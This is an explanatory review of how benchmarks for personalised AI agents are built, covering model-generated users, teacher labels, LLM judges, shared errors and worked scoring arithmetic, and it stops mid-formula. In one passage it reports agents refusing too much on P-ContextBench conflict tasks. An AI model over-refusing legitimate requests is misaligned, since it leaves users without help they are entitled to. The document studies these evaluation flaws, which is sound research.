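# Model-written tasks and model-made labels in benchmarks for personalised agents

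## How a test of a personalised agent is made

A personalised agent is an AI system that uses information about a particular user to choose actions or answers that suit that user. Examples include a shopping assistant that has a record of what a customer bought last month and a program that operates a phone on its owner's behalf. Most personalised agents run on a large language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text to continue any text it receives. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes personalisation as the process that lets the same task end differently for different users.

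Researchers compare such agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring. A benchmark for personalised agents needs users and a record of what each one would have wanted. Real users are expensive and their data is private, so language models now often invent the users, and often supply the answers too. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from ACL 2025, a large conference on language technology. Eighteen used synthetic users, 17 used language models as judges, and two ran studies with real end users. An agent tested with model-made users and answers may look better adapted to its user than it is.

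### The parts of a task

Ines, an invented user, has forty past orders in a food-delivery app. Thirty-one were for the same spicy noodle soup, delivered to her desk or her flat. The other nine were for wraps, all delivered to a meeting room. Today she types "order me lunch for the meeting", and an agent has to pick a dish.

The user record is whatever the agent receives about the user, here the forty orders. It may be a profile, a history of actions or conversations, or both. The instruction is the request she typed, which the agent must carry out in this task. The label is the answer or action that counts as correct for that user, here one particular dish. The scoring rule turns the agent's choice into a number, for instance one point if the dish matches the label and zero if it does not.

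A language model can supply any of these. The model that writes a benchmark's users, histories or instructions is called its generator. From a one-line description of Ines, it can produce forty plausible orders in seconds. Some benchmarks mix real and generated parts. *Act2Intention* (2026) has one subset with real phone logs, one with further logs that a model wrote for personas drawn from real behaviour, and one where a model wrote both the personas and the logs. For the instructions in *AI PERSONA*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2024) had a model play each user and write that user's questions.

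A good instruction for testing personalisation omits a detail that the agent must fill in from what it knows about the user. "Order me a falafel wrap" already states the user's choice, so it wouldn't test this. The test set in *Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability* (2026) pairs the phone records of 82 users with deliberately ambiguous requests, such as a request to check updates that doesn't name the app or the content. The agent has to work out the intended action from the user's history.

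Scoring may also rely on a language model. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) covers 20 user preferences about how an agent should behave in conversation. Fixed rules, such as counting the agent's questions, are used to score six of them, and a language model scores the other 14. *PersonaTrail* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model, Qwen3.6-27B, for all generation and automatic checking, and the researchers then review what is left by hand.

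### Four ways to settle what the user wanted

The label is where the trouble starts, because "what Ines wanted" can come from four quite different places.

A label can come from the user's own choice. If Ines is a real customer, the app's log shows what she ordered that day. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses shopping data in this way. The correct answer is the product a shopper bought, and the wrong answers are products the same shopper looked at but did not buy. Such a label records what a person did, which can differ from what she wanted. Ines may have ordered a salad because the wrap shop had closed early, or because the app put salads at the top of the screen. *APeB* names the same confounders for its purchases, listing the platform's product ranking, stock, and the platform's other interventions.

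The designers choose a planted label before the user record exists, and the generator writes the record to fit it. For example, the designers decide that Ines eats nothing messy in meetings, and the generator writes forty orders in which every meeting-room delivery is a wrap. The correct answer for her next meeting is then a wrap. In *P-ContextBench*, Brown, Bari and colleagues (2026) start with a list of hidden facts about each invented person and have a model scatter hints through messages and calendar entries. A separate model then checks that a reader could work out the facts from the hints and that no hint reveals one outright. *AdaptArena* (2026) gets a similar result by collecting browsing histories that follow stated preferences and then removing those statements from the test tasks.

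A planted label records a preference that the test's designers chose for Ines, an invented user, so it cannot misrepresent her. However, the written record may not support the label. If the label is wraps but the forty orders point as strongly to soup, an agent that chooses soup loses the point even though it read the record properly.

A teacher label is one that a language model produces by reading a user's information and deciding what the user would want. Ines may be a real user, but nobody asks her what she wants. If the model counts dishes and overlooks the delivery addresses, it will label soup as her preference. In *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, Otero and Parapar (2026) use one model to summarise a person's taste from past film ratings and then rate films the person had not rated. They checked the method on films the person had rated,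 withholding those ratings from the model. The model's ratings differed from the person's by 0.62 to 1.11 points on average, on a scale with a maximum of five, depending on what information it had.

A teacher model's label is an opinion, and it remains one when several models vote on it. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), three models vote on which preferences a simulated user has revealed. A fixed table, combined with a schedule of planned preference changes, then turns the majority's view into a set of acceptable actions. The paper calls the resulting labels "constructed, not inferred". That description fits the table and the schedule, but the votes are three models' interpretations of a conversation.

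The last source is a judge, a language model that scores an agent's output directly, with or without a label. The judge can receive the forty orders and the agent's choice and return a four out of five, even if nobody has written down "wrap" or "soup" as the right answer. In *PrefIx* (2026), the judge's prompt includes the instruction "Determine what score the user would give based on the user's preferences." The score is again a model's estimate, and the judge makes it after seeing the agent's answer, so the way the agent presents its choice can affect it.

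Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) tested the accuracy of such opinions in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* They gave four models a description of a real person and asked which of two answers that person would prefer. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, matched the person's own answer 72.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models are old now, but part of the difficulty is that the descriptions leave out information any judge would need. For example, you can't tell much about what somebody likes to drink from knowing that they are a doctor. The paper also distinguishes first-person evaluation, by the user concerned, from third-person evaluation, by somebody working from a description of that user. Teacher labels and judges' scores are always third-person.

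In practice, benchmarks combine these sources. For example, Brown and colleagues plant their facts and then use a model to grade each answer against the key.

### Why a wrong label is hard to notice

Anyone who multiplies 17 by 23 can catch an answer key that gives 381. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and if the tests are bad, another programmer can show why. No such check exists for whether an agent chose the right lunch for someone. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) points out that a personalised agent's environment includes a human being, whose intent and satisfaction are only partly observable. Otero and Parapar make a related contrast between document search, where different users can share a judgement of whether a page is relevant to a query, and recommendation, where whether a film is a good choice depends on who will watch it.

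A second opinion on a label is of limited help. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) selects questions suitable for personalisation by asking whether two completely reasonable people could disagree about which answer is better. This filter is sensible, but it means that a stranger has no grounds for objecting to a wrong label on the questions most worth including. For example, "soup" looks like a fine label for somebody who has ordered it 31 times, even if it is wrong. Users are not fully reliable either, and Otero and Parapar cite earlier studies in which people who rated the same items twice gave inconsistent ratings. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) still describes direct human judgement as the most informative signal, though an expensive one.

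With no outside fact to check against, researchers often report how far two labellers agree. The usual figure is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

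*iPrefBench* (2026) reports that its judge and its human annotators agreed 95.2% of the time on which required details an agent had asked its user for, with a kappa of 0.90. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 52% agreement. Agreement is often much lower on more subjective questions. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), three annotators judged whether statements that a model had extracted about users were sound, and their kappa was 0.314. Even a high kappa doesn't show that the labels are correct, because two labellers who use the same wrong criterion can agree completely.

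### What a high score leaves open

An agent that knows nothing about a user could do quite well on a test of personalisation by choosing whatever is most popular. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) reports a similar result. Each system had to rank one item that a user had liked against 99 that the user had never interacted with. A model working from written user profiles scored between 0.51 and 0.54, while a list of the most popular items, identical for every user, scored 0.697.

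The figure to look for is the personalisation gain, which is an agent's score with the user record minus its score without it. Xu and colleagues list it as "Preference Lift". In the shopping data of Yang and colleagues, each shopper had about 14 candidate products, so a random guess would find the purchased one roughly 7% of the time. Given the shopper's last and most specific search query but no history, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 put the right product first in 33.4% of cases. With sixty records from the shopper's history, it reached 37.4%. The gain was only four percentage points, so most of the score came from reading the query.

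The choice of wrong answers matters just as much. On vaguer, earlier queries, the same model with the same amount of history scored 95.9% when the alternatives were random products and 25.6% when they were products the shopper had considered. If Ines's options are a wrap, a phone charger and a bag of cement, an agent can pick the wrap without knowing her preferences.

The score for answers written without the user's profile should also be subtracted from a judge's score. On the test by Wang and colleagues, answers written without the profile received 7.35 for personalisation, and answers written with the true profile received 7.78, a gain of 0.43. The gain can also be negative. *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (2026) cites prior work in which models without personal information often beat models that had it, and trains its own system to skip the user's profile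 when consulting it does not help.

A gain in score after an agent reads a user's history does not prove that it has learned anything specific to that user. Forty lunch orders from a stranger in the same city would also teach it what lunch costs and when it should arrive. *Less Is Personal* (2026) controls for this by substituting matching records from other people and counting only the extra benefit of the user's own. Yang and colleagues ran a similar check and found that shoppers' own histories gave better results than shuffled ones. Neither comparison corrects a wrong label. If the teacher model chose soup as the right answer when the user wanted a wrap, an agent that switches from salad to soup after reading the user's forty orders still shows a gain.

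### Three suspected faults

A test is circular when its maker and the agent under test miss the same things. The obvious case is one model in both roles, but using two related models may be enough. Developers often have a teacher model answer many prompts, then train a student model until it tends to give the same answers. The student learns much of the teacher's skill this way, and can also learn its mistakes.

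A shared error occurs when the tested model and the label maker give the same wrong answer. If both overlook the delivery addresses and answer "soup", the agent earns a point even though its answer is wrong for Ines. Self-bias is the advantage a model has on a test that it wrote, labelled or judged. Preference leakage is a narrower term for when a judge gives inflated scores to a model trained on data from that judge or a model related to it.

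Generated text may also contain clues that make the test too easy. A model told to write a user who eats tidily in meetings may make the pattern too obvious, so that the user orders a wrap at all nine meetings and mentions clean shirts in the delivery notes. The task instruction may also reveal the preference by asking for "something tidy". An agent can then find the answer by noticing what stands out, which is much easier than working out the habits of a real person, whose behaviour is less consistent. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues rewrite their questions so that they do not reveal the user's traits, and Brown and colleagues regenerate any hints that their checking model flags as too explicit.

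Finally, judges may reward an answer for visibly using what is known about the user, even when this doesn't help. Suppose that the agent orders the soup and adds, "I know how much you love spicy noodles!" The remark shows that the agent has read the record, but the lunch is still wrong. In *LUNAR* (2026), the judge compares an answer written with a user's behaviour logs against one written without them, and assesses "the personalization expressed in each response" rather than whether the user is better off. Judges with access to a user's profile preferred tailored suggestions to generic ones in 91 to 95% of the comparisons by Balepur and colleagues, so the tailoring was easy to recognise, but users may not have wanted it. Zhang and colleagues asked people, who found the personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while model judges gave them inflated scores. *UXBench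 Pro* (2026) likewise finds that the apparent value of personalisation depends strongly on whether the evaluator knows the user. Some designers now penalise unnecessary personalisation. Under the scoring rules of *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), an answer should personalise only as much as the situation calls for, and a phrase like "I know you like X" counts as an outright failure.

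## Published benchmarks: who writes the tasks and who supplies the answers

Model-made tests are now the norm in research on personalisation. In the review by Balepur and colleagues, only ten of the 17 papers that used model judges checked those judges. The review's counts don't show which jobs the models did, and it matters a good deal whether a model wrote Ines's old lunch orders or decided what she wanted for lunch today.

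Designers usually explain in their papers who wrote the tasks and who supplied the answers. Of the five benchmarks compared here, *PersonaTrail*, *P-ContextBench* and *iPrefBench* were mentioned earlier. The fourth, *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tests agents that order deliveries, book tables and arrange travel. The fifth, *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), tests agents that operate an Android phone, on tasks such as ordering lunch.

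### Who did what

| Benchmark | Users and their records | Instructions | Labels | Scorer, and simulated user if any | Related models among those tested | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PersonaTrail* | Qwen3.6-27B, starting from a public set of personas | Qwen3.6-27B | Planted by Qwen3.6-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro, plus rules | Qwen3.6-27B itself; Gemini-3-Flash | All samples that passed automatic screening; 300 of the judge's verdicts |
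| *P-ContextBench* | GPT-5.5, starting from demographic sketches | GPT-5.5 | Facts planted by GPT-5.5, which also wrote the answer keys | A separate language model | GPT-5.4-mini | 300 of the judge's decisions |
| *iPrefBench* | One persona from an earlier benchmark; Claude Sonnet 5 worded the history | Drafted by coding agents, revised by people | Profile extracted by coding agents, revised by people | Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles | Claude Sonnet 5 itself; Claude Opus 5 | Every task, twice; 100 scored attempts; 89 replies from the simulated user |
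| *VitaBench 2.0* | Profiles by people, histories by a language model | People | People | GPT-4.1 in both roles | GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and other OpenAI models | Histories, and the shops and products on offer |
| *KnowU-Bench* | Four role profiles with phone logs | Task templates | Preferences in a hidden profile | Rules plus a language model; GPT-4o plays the user | No OpenAI model | 26 scored attempts |

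In at least four of the five benchmarks, the researchers tested a model that had helped to make or score the benchmark, or a closely related model. Claude Sonnet 5 has the most roles. In *iPrefBench*, it writes the text of the user's history, plays the user, grades the attempts and is one of the agents under test.

The published rankings can't show whether models benefited from helping to create or run a benchmark. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 took the top two places on *iPrefBench*, fully completing 47.7% and 39.2% of tasks, but a Claude model also came first on *VitaBench 2.0*, where an OpenAI model did the scoring. Qwen3.6-27B wrote all of *PersonaTrail* but completed only 53.6% of the single-website preference tasks with the best memory system, while Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 62.7% on a sample of a quarter of the tasks. A model can receive points it hasn't earned and still finish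 behind a stronger one, so its rank is poor evidence either way. Detecting those points would require a second version of the same test, with a different model writing or scoring it. *iPrefBench* reports consistent results when Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated some of the grading. This is reassuring about the grading, but Claude Sonnet 5 had still played the user in those attempts.

### Planting facts in an invented life

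Each person in *P-ContextBench* begins as a short demographic sketch, with an age, an occupation, a home town and some hobbies. Brown and colleagues took 100 of these sketches from an NVIDIA collection that follows US census distributions. GPT-5.5 then expands each sketch into a life story through an interview of more than 100 questions, covering family, work, health, money and daily routine.

The interview in *P-ContextBench* builds on an earlier project in which Joon Sung Park's team interviewed 1,052 real Americans and had language models simulate each of them from the transcript. The simulations reproduced those people's answers to a large social survey well, with a normalised accuracy of 0.85. That figure doesn't carry over to the invented people in *P-ContextBench*, because there are no real people to compare them with.

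The next step distils each interview into about 100 hidden facts, such as traits, routines, goals or constraints. The generator takes two or three facts that would naturally occur together and writes four or five messages or calendar entries that hint at them. A disease, for example, may show up only as pharmacy pickups and copayments. GPT-5.4 checks these fragments, and the generator has up to three attempts to pass. About 87% of the 18,261 fragments in the final set passed at the first attempt, and GPT-5.4 rejected another 2,904. The fragments then go into a log with two and a half times as much filler, such as errands, reminders and casual plans.

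This deals sensibly with the risk that the record doesn't support a planted label. However, the fragments only have to be clear to GPT-5.4, a close relative of the model that wrote them. If both models link a calendar entry to an illness, the fragment passes even if a human reader wouldn't see the connection. The paper's human annotators checked how the judge graded answers, not whether the fragments were clear.

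When a question is about which illness somebody has, the answer key just repeats a planted fact. But 2,823 of the 4,810 test cases (59%) need an answer that goes beyond the planted facts. In 1,360 of them, the agent must name a motive, an identity or some other pattern behind a person's habits. In the other 1,463, it must decide how to respond to a request that conflicts with the person's circumstances. Brown and colleagues give the example of a user with diabetes who asks the agent to buy chocolate. The agent is supposed to warn, ask or suggest an alternative, and simply buying the chocolate counts as wrong.

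The user's diabetes is a fact set by the benchmark, but whether this user would prefer a warning to the chocolate is a matter of opinion. An adult who has lived with diabetes for twenty years might find the warning irritating. Labels of this kind are teacher labels on top of planted facts. This affects how to read the results, because the researchers attribute 13.6% of the failures on these conflict cases to refusing too much, and GPT-5.5's labels determine what counts as too much.

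### Reading preferences out of a record

*iPrefBench* works in the opposite direction, starting with a record and deriving a set of preferences from it. Its one user, Jordan Avery, comes from an earlier benchmark, iOSWorld, which filled 26 imitation iPhone apps with data about this fictional person. Avery's history contains 3,051 events, including bank transfers, restaurant bookings, workouts and group chats.

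Coding agents, which are language models set up to read and write files, extracted a profile with 92 entries from this data, such as Jordan's favourite restaurants, usual airline seat and clothing sizes. Each entry is linked to the events that support it, and people checked the entries against those events. The agent under test sees only the history, not the profile. The simulated user relies on the profile to answer questions, and the judge uses it to decide what to reward.

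Coding agents also drafted 188 tasks, each leaving out some details. In a request to book "my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the restaurant is in the history, but the time and party size are not, so the agent has to ask for them. Eight reviewers decided whether an agent should infer or ask for each missing detail. Two more people then carried out the tasks in the simulator. The final benchmark has 130 tasks.

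Where the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed, the reviewers changed Jordan's history until it supported a clear answer. A label that started as a model's reading of the history could therefore become a planted label, because the reviewers edited the history to fit it. This is fair to the agents, since none of them loses a point over a preference that the history doesn't show. But it also removes the weak or mixed evidence that real assistants constantly have to deal with. If Ines had ordered five wraps and four salads for her meetings, a reviewer could change two of the salads to wraps, but her actual assistant would have to work from the original orders.

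All 130 tasks also concern the same person, Jordan Avery. A high score shows that an agent serves Jordan well, but Jordan's habits may be easier or harder to infer than other people's.

### Letting people write the preferences

For *VitaBench 2.0*, people wrote the profiles of 56 users, their preferences (about 41 per user), the tasks, and the criteria for scoring them. Chen and colleagues, several of whom work at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, write that language models "alone are insufficient for generating high-quality user data" because of biases and invented details. They did use a language model to write the histories and the shops.

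One of the users is a teacher in Leshan who likes fruit tea with half the usual sugar and no ice. Annotators decided that in April 2026 her taste would narrow to watermelon. To generate her history for that period, they gave the model her profile, her new preferences, required remarks and purchases, and irrelevant material to include. In the generated history, she orders a mango drink on 14 April and then tells her assistant that only watermelon still tastes refreshing. The next day she asks for a fruit tea, and the assistant suggests watermelon. People reviewed these histories for contradictions and for preferences revealed unintentionally.

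A model then generated the shops' products. Each task has at least 40 products from 10 to 15 merchants, and exactly one product meets all the criteria. At least two other merchants must have a higher rating than the one that sells it, so an agent that always picks the top-rated shop fails. Many of the wrong products fully match the user's request and fail only on a preference she didn't mention.

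Humans decided what the users in *VitaBench 2.0* like, which removes one source of shared errors but doesn't guarantee that the history supports each label. Some preference changes deliberately leave no trace in the history. The paper's examples include a user who wants lighter meals while ill and one whose pregnancy-related preferences lapse when the pregnancy ends. An agent that keeps applying the old preference fails the criteria, even if it has read everything it was given. GPT-4.1 does the scoring, so the results still depend on a model's judgement.

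### Starting from real people

A designer can avoid inventing people by starting from real behaviour, as the shopping benchmark *APeB* does with purchases. Chen and colleagues, reviewing earlier work for *KnowU-Bench*, say that FingerTip 20K draws on long-term records of phone use and that PersonalAlign tests whether an agent can use a user's past behaviour to resolve a vague instruction.

To turn a log of real behaviour into a test, a person or a model has to write a vague request and decide which answer is right. For example, if a log shows that somebody opened the same food app on most Fridays at seven, the request might be "get me dinner" and the answer might be that app. As with the purchases in *APeB*, the habit may not reflect a preference. A human annotator who reads a stranger's log and marks the preference is doing the same job as a teacher model, with the same evidence. The annotator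 may do it better, and won't share errors with the tested model merely through common training. But the label is still a third-person judgement unless somebody asks the phone's owner.

*KnowU-Bench* and *iPrefBench* both stress another drawback of real records, which is that the agent can't ask the user anything. If the sensible thing is to ask "How many people are coming?", an agent working from somebody's old records has nobody to ask, and a test that uses only those records may reward a lucky guess.

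### The case for invented users

Builders of synthetic benchmarks have strong reasons to invent their data, starting with the privacy of the real people whose records they would otherwise need. Forty lunch orders are enough to reveal where Ines works and when she is there. A full phone log would add her health, her finances and her private messages, and the messages would expose friends who never agreed to take part. Brown and colleagues call such records "difficult to access, collect, or share ethically because of privacy concerns". In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation limits what researchers may do with data about identifiable people, and it is stricter still about health data. Benchmarks increase the privacy risk because other researchers need a copy of the data to repeat the test, and nobody can recall a log once it is public.

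Invented users also save money and a great deal of time. *VitaBench 2.0* uses histories that cover 4.3 years on average, with about 2,093 events per user. To get the same from volunteers, researchers would have to find people with intact records or wait more than four years while new ones accumulated. One full evaluation of one model with one kind of memory takes 3,276 runs, and each run needs a user. A real person would quit early, and their answers would drift long before that. GPT-4.1 can simulate the user under the same instructions every time.

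Control over difficulty makes experiments possible. To test whether agents were failing because there was too much filler around the evidence, Brown and colleagues raised the ratio of filler to evidence from 1 to 1 to 2.5 to 1. Accuracy on the harder tasks went from 51.2% to 50.5%, a difference small enough to be chance, so the amount of filler was not the main problem, at least within that range. Nobody could run the same experiment on a real person's messages without first knowing which ones were evidence.

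Designers can also make a simulated user's preferences change. In ten *iPrefBench* tasks, they altered the recent history so that it departs from the long-run habit. For example, Jordan might have a long record of window seats followed by some months of aisle seats. Agents chose correctly less often on these tasks than on the benchmark as a whole, although they carried out the required operations about as well as usual. With a real traveller, researchers would first have to establish that the switch reflected a change in taste rather than a lack of window seats. Each user in *PersonaTrail* has a fixed taste, but Yang and colleagues point out that their pipeline could produce a change by switching the preference partway through the history.

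The last argument for invented users is that their records come with an answer key. Real records seldom do, because explicit statements of preference are, according to Xu and colleagues, highly informative but rare in practice. When Jordan asks the agent to repay a friend for last night's show, the designers have already decided that the friend is Theo Nguyen and the amount is $85. They could therefore measure whether an agent asked for exactly what it lacked. The best agent obtained only 44% of the details that it could not have known without asking. This is a useful finding about how current agents behave, whether or not Jordan resembles a real person.

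Yang and colleagues tested whether their invented users behave like people by comparing the generated browsing with 443,652 sessions from real online shoppers. The median generated session had nine events and the median real one had eight. Sessions returned to a page already seen 73.4% of the time in the generated data and 71.1% in the real data. Yang and colleagues had removed one-click visits from the real sessions, which made the match easier. More importantly, the comparison covers browsing patterns such as session length and repeat visits to pages, but not the shoppers' tastes.

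The designers acknowledge this sort of gap. Yang and colleagues write that their profiles and intents "might not fully represent the diversity of real human populations". Chen and colleagues say that they built the users of *VitaBench 2.0* for "precise control over preference dynamics and task difficulty", and that "more open-ended measures of user satisfaction are beyond the scope of this work". The second limitation is more important. Generating more kinds of user could fix a lack of diversity, but it would not add anyone who could be satisfied or disappointed.

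The case for invented users is therefore convincing for testing whether an agent can find scattered information about someone, combine it and notice what is missing, but much weaker for testing whether people would be better off with the agent.

### What the human checks cover

All five papers report that people checked something, but the checks are mostly for consistency, which doesn't establish that the labels are right. Suppose a reviewer receives Ines's planted preference for tidy food in meetings, her nine meeting-room wraps, and the label "wrap". These are consistent, so the task passes, but the reviewer hasn't found out whether a person with those nine orders behind her would choose a wrap today. That would require asking a person to choose, preferably without showing her the label first.

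The review of *PersonaTrail* is thorough by the standards of the field. The authors confirmed that no request gave away the answer, that the recorded browsing applied the stated preference, and that dates and references were in order. They also checked that the browsing reflected "genuine user tastes rather than generic categories". Because the users are invented, "genuine" can only mean specific and consistent here. Qwen3.6-27B chose each taste by exploring a website on the user's behalf and picking a value, such as mystery novels on a library site. The pipeline then kept that value fixed for every later visit.

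Checks on judges are even further removed from the user. In *PersonaTrail*, three authors graded 300 attempts with the same instructions and information as the judge. They agreed with it on 97% of attempts to return to a page from the user's past, 95% of decisions about whether the agent had reached a suitable page, and 88% of decisions about whether it had applied the user's preference. Agreement was lowest, though still high, on the one measure that concerns personalisation. But the graders could see the planted preference, so their agreement shows only that the judge can recognise when an agent has followed a written preference. It would have been just as high if the preference had been absurd. The same limitation applies to *P-ContextBench*, where annotators agreed with the judge more than 95% of the time across 300 cases.

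In *iPrefBench*, people also inspected 89 exchanges with the simulated user and found that 86 of the replies stuck to the profile and answered exactly what the agent had asked. This suggests that the simulator rarely makes things up, but a simulator that sticks to the profile will also repeat any mistake in it.

A task from *VitaBench 2.0* shows that a label can fit a person's profile without matching what that person would choose. A 26-year-old woman asks for a bowl of *tong sui*, a Cantonese sweet soup, at room temperature and delivered to her home. The scoring criteria also require durian, because her profile says she likes it. A reviewer who compares the criteria with the profile will find no error, but the woman might have been happy with mango. An agent that orders mango fails the task, just as it would if it sent the soup to the wrong address.

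When the researchers gave agents the correct preferences outright, DeepSeek's models still averaged only 52.7% and Claude's 51.2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents have trouble applying preferences even when they know them. The low scores may also be partly due to criteria of this kind, if they rejected some choices that the user would have accepted. Asking people to do the same tasks with the same list of preferences would help separate the two explanations.

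The check in *KnowU-Bench* comes closest to testing whether an agent did well by its user. Four experts rated 26 attempts, and their average ratings were closer to the benchmark's combined score, which uses rules and a model judge, than to a score based on rules alone. The sample is small, and the experts were rating on behalf of four roles: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. The agents did worst, on average, for the grandmother. No grandmother took part in the check, so it can't show whether the agents misread an older user's habits or the profile was a younger person's idea of what a grandmother wants.

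## The arithmetic of scoring against a model's labels

Consistency checks don't measure how many of a benchmark's labels are wrong for the user. If some are wrong, an agent's score may be too high or too low, depending on how often the agent and the label maker make the same mistakes.

### Where the points come from

Each task involves three answers: the user's own choice, the teacher label and the agent's answer. The agent gets a point when its answer matches the label, which can happen in only two ways. Either both match the user's choice, or both are the same wrong answer. Over a whole benchmark, therefore:

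score against teacher labels = share of tasks where both are right + share where both give the same wrong answer

The agent's true accuracy is how often it matches the users' own choices. That includes tasks where the agent is right and the teacher is wrong, which earn nothing under teacher labels. Subtracting true accuracy from the score gives:

score − true accuracy = share with the same wrong answer − share where only the agent is right

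Suppose Ines wants a wrap, but the teacher model labelled the correct order as soup. An agent that orders soup gets a point it shouldn't, an agent that orders the wrap misses a point it should get, and an agent that orders a salad gets zero, as it should. So wrong labels raise an agent's score only if, on the mislabelled tasks, the agent repeats the teacher's errors more often than it orders what the user wants.

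### Three agents and one teacher

In an invented benchmark of 100 tasks with four options each, the teacher is right on 70. That is close to the accuracy Dong and colleagues measured for GPT-4, although their test had only two options.

Agent A is right on 60 of 100 tasks, and its errors are independent of the teacher's. The teacher is also right on 70% of those 60 tasks, which gives A 42 points. Both are wrong on 30% of the other 40 tasks, or 12 tasks. Each task has three wrong options, so they pick the same one a third of the time, which adds 4 points and brings A's score to 46.

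Agent B is also right on 60 tasks, but all of them are among the 70 the teacher labelled correctly, and B repeats 24 of the teacher's 30 errors, so it scores 84. Agent C is right on 80 tasks, with independent errors like A's, and scores 58.

| Agent | Right for the user | Both right | Same wrong answer | Score against teacher labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 42 | 4 | 46 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 24 | 84 |
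| C | 80 | 56 | 2 | 58 |
| Perfect copy of the teacher | 70 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Agent that is always right | 100 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

C is right 20 times more often than B but scores 26 points lower. Even an agent that gave every user exactly what they wanted would score lower than B.

Inflation is not automatic, though. A and C both score well below their true accuracy. If *a* is an agent's accuracy, *t* the teacher's and *k* the number of options, independent errors give an expected score of

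*at* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *t*) / (*k* − 1)

With this teacher and four options, that comes to 10 percentage points plus 0.6 times the agent's accuracy. Agents with independent errors therefore stay in the right order, but the gaps between them shrink by 40%, so the 20-point gap between A and C becomes 12 points.

Bad labels were known to distort rankings well before language models started making them. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that practitioners are more likely to pick a model that isn't the best when label errors are common. Making the labels more accurate doesn't necessarily solve this. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates one annotator that flips 15% of labels at random and another that is 93.6% accurate but makes most of its mistakes in one group of cases. The second can still seriously bias a study's conclusions. Similarly,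 knowing that the teacher in an agent benchmark is 94% accurate doesn't tell us which agents make the same mistakes as the teacher in the other 6% of cases.

### What happens to the personalisation gain

Subtracting the agent's score without the user record won't reliably fix this, because the advantage an agent gets from resembling the teacher often differs between the two runs.

Suppose B scores 50 without the record, against both the teacher labels and the users' own choices. With the record, it scores 84 against the teacher labels and 60 against the users' choices. Its gain is 34 points by the teacher labels and 10 by the users' choices, so 24 of the 34 points are spurious.

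For example, suppose that without the record, B is right on 45 tasks that the teacher gets right and 5 that the teacher gets wrong, and repeats 5 of the teacher's errors. With the record, the tasks that both get right rise by 15 to 60, and the shared errors rise by 19 to 24, which together make the gain of 34. But B also loses the 5 tasks on which it alone was right, so its real gain is 15 minus 5, or 10.

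A shared error cancels if it occurs in both runs. The teacher and the agent may both pick sandwiches for any office meeting, for example, regardless of who is eating. If a user hates sandwiches, the agent gets an undeserved point both with the record and without it, and the subtraction removes both points. A shared error that depends on the record, such as overlooking Ines's delivery addresses, doesn't cancel, because the agent can make it only after seeing her orders. The undeserved point then counts as gain. Such misreadings of the user are the errors a personalisation test most needs to catch. Using a stranger's record as the baseline doesn't help, because the stranger's orders won't lead the agent to the same misreading.

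Scoring against the teacher's labels can also understate a gain. If an agent with independent errors improved from 50 to 60 when scored against the users' choices, it would go from 40 to 46 when scored against the teacher's labels, a gain of only 6. B makes the same improvement on the users' choices, but its gain on the teacher's labels is almost six times as large.

The measured gain from a user's record also depends on how the run without the record is set up. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) found that users' histories raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points compared with a model trained without them. The gain appeared to be 4.8 points when they instead took a model trained with histories and removed them only for the test, presumably in part because that model was missing its usual input. They also found that category labels alone reproduced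 86% of the accuracy gap between a user's own history and a random user's, so most of that gap came from the topics.

Scores also depend on what information the evaluator is given. In *UXBench Pro*, an evaluator without the user's profile preferred the answer written without the profile in 62.5% of comparisons. When the evaluator was given the profile, this fell to 54.8%, although the answers were identical. A scrambled profile removed 57% of the shift, which suggests that this share came from matching answers to the right user.

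### How often real models make the same mistakes

B is an invented case, so its score matters only if real models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. On HELM, a public leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the models in a pair gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, against 12.7% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

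For a model's score to be inflated, it must fail on the same tasks as the teacher and pick the same wrong options. If A and the teacher picked the same wrong option on 60% of the 12 tasks that both get wrong, A would score about 49, still well below its accuracy of 60. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) separates these two components. It multiplies the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is, by the chance that they then give the same wrong answer. For B and the teacher, this is 30/40 × 24/30, or 0.60. For A and the teacher, it is 12/58 × 4/12, or about 0.07.

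The formula for how often two models fail together appears in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*:

share where both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

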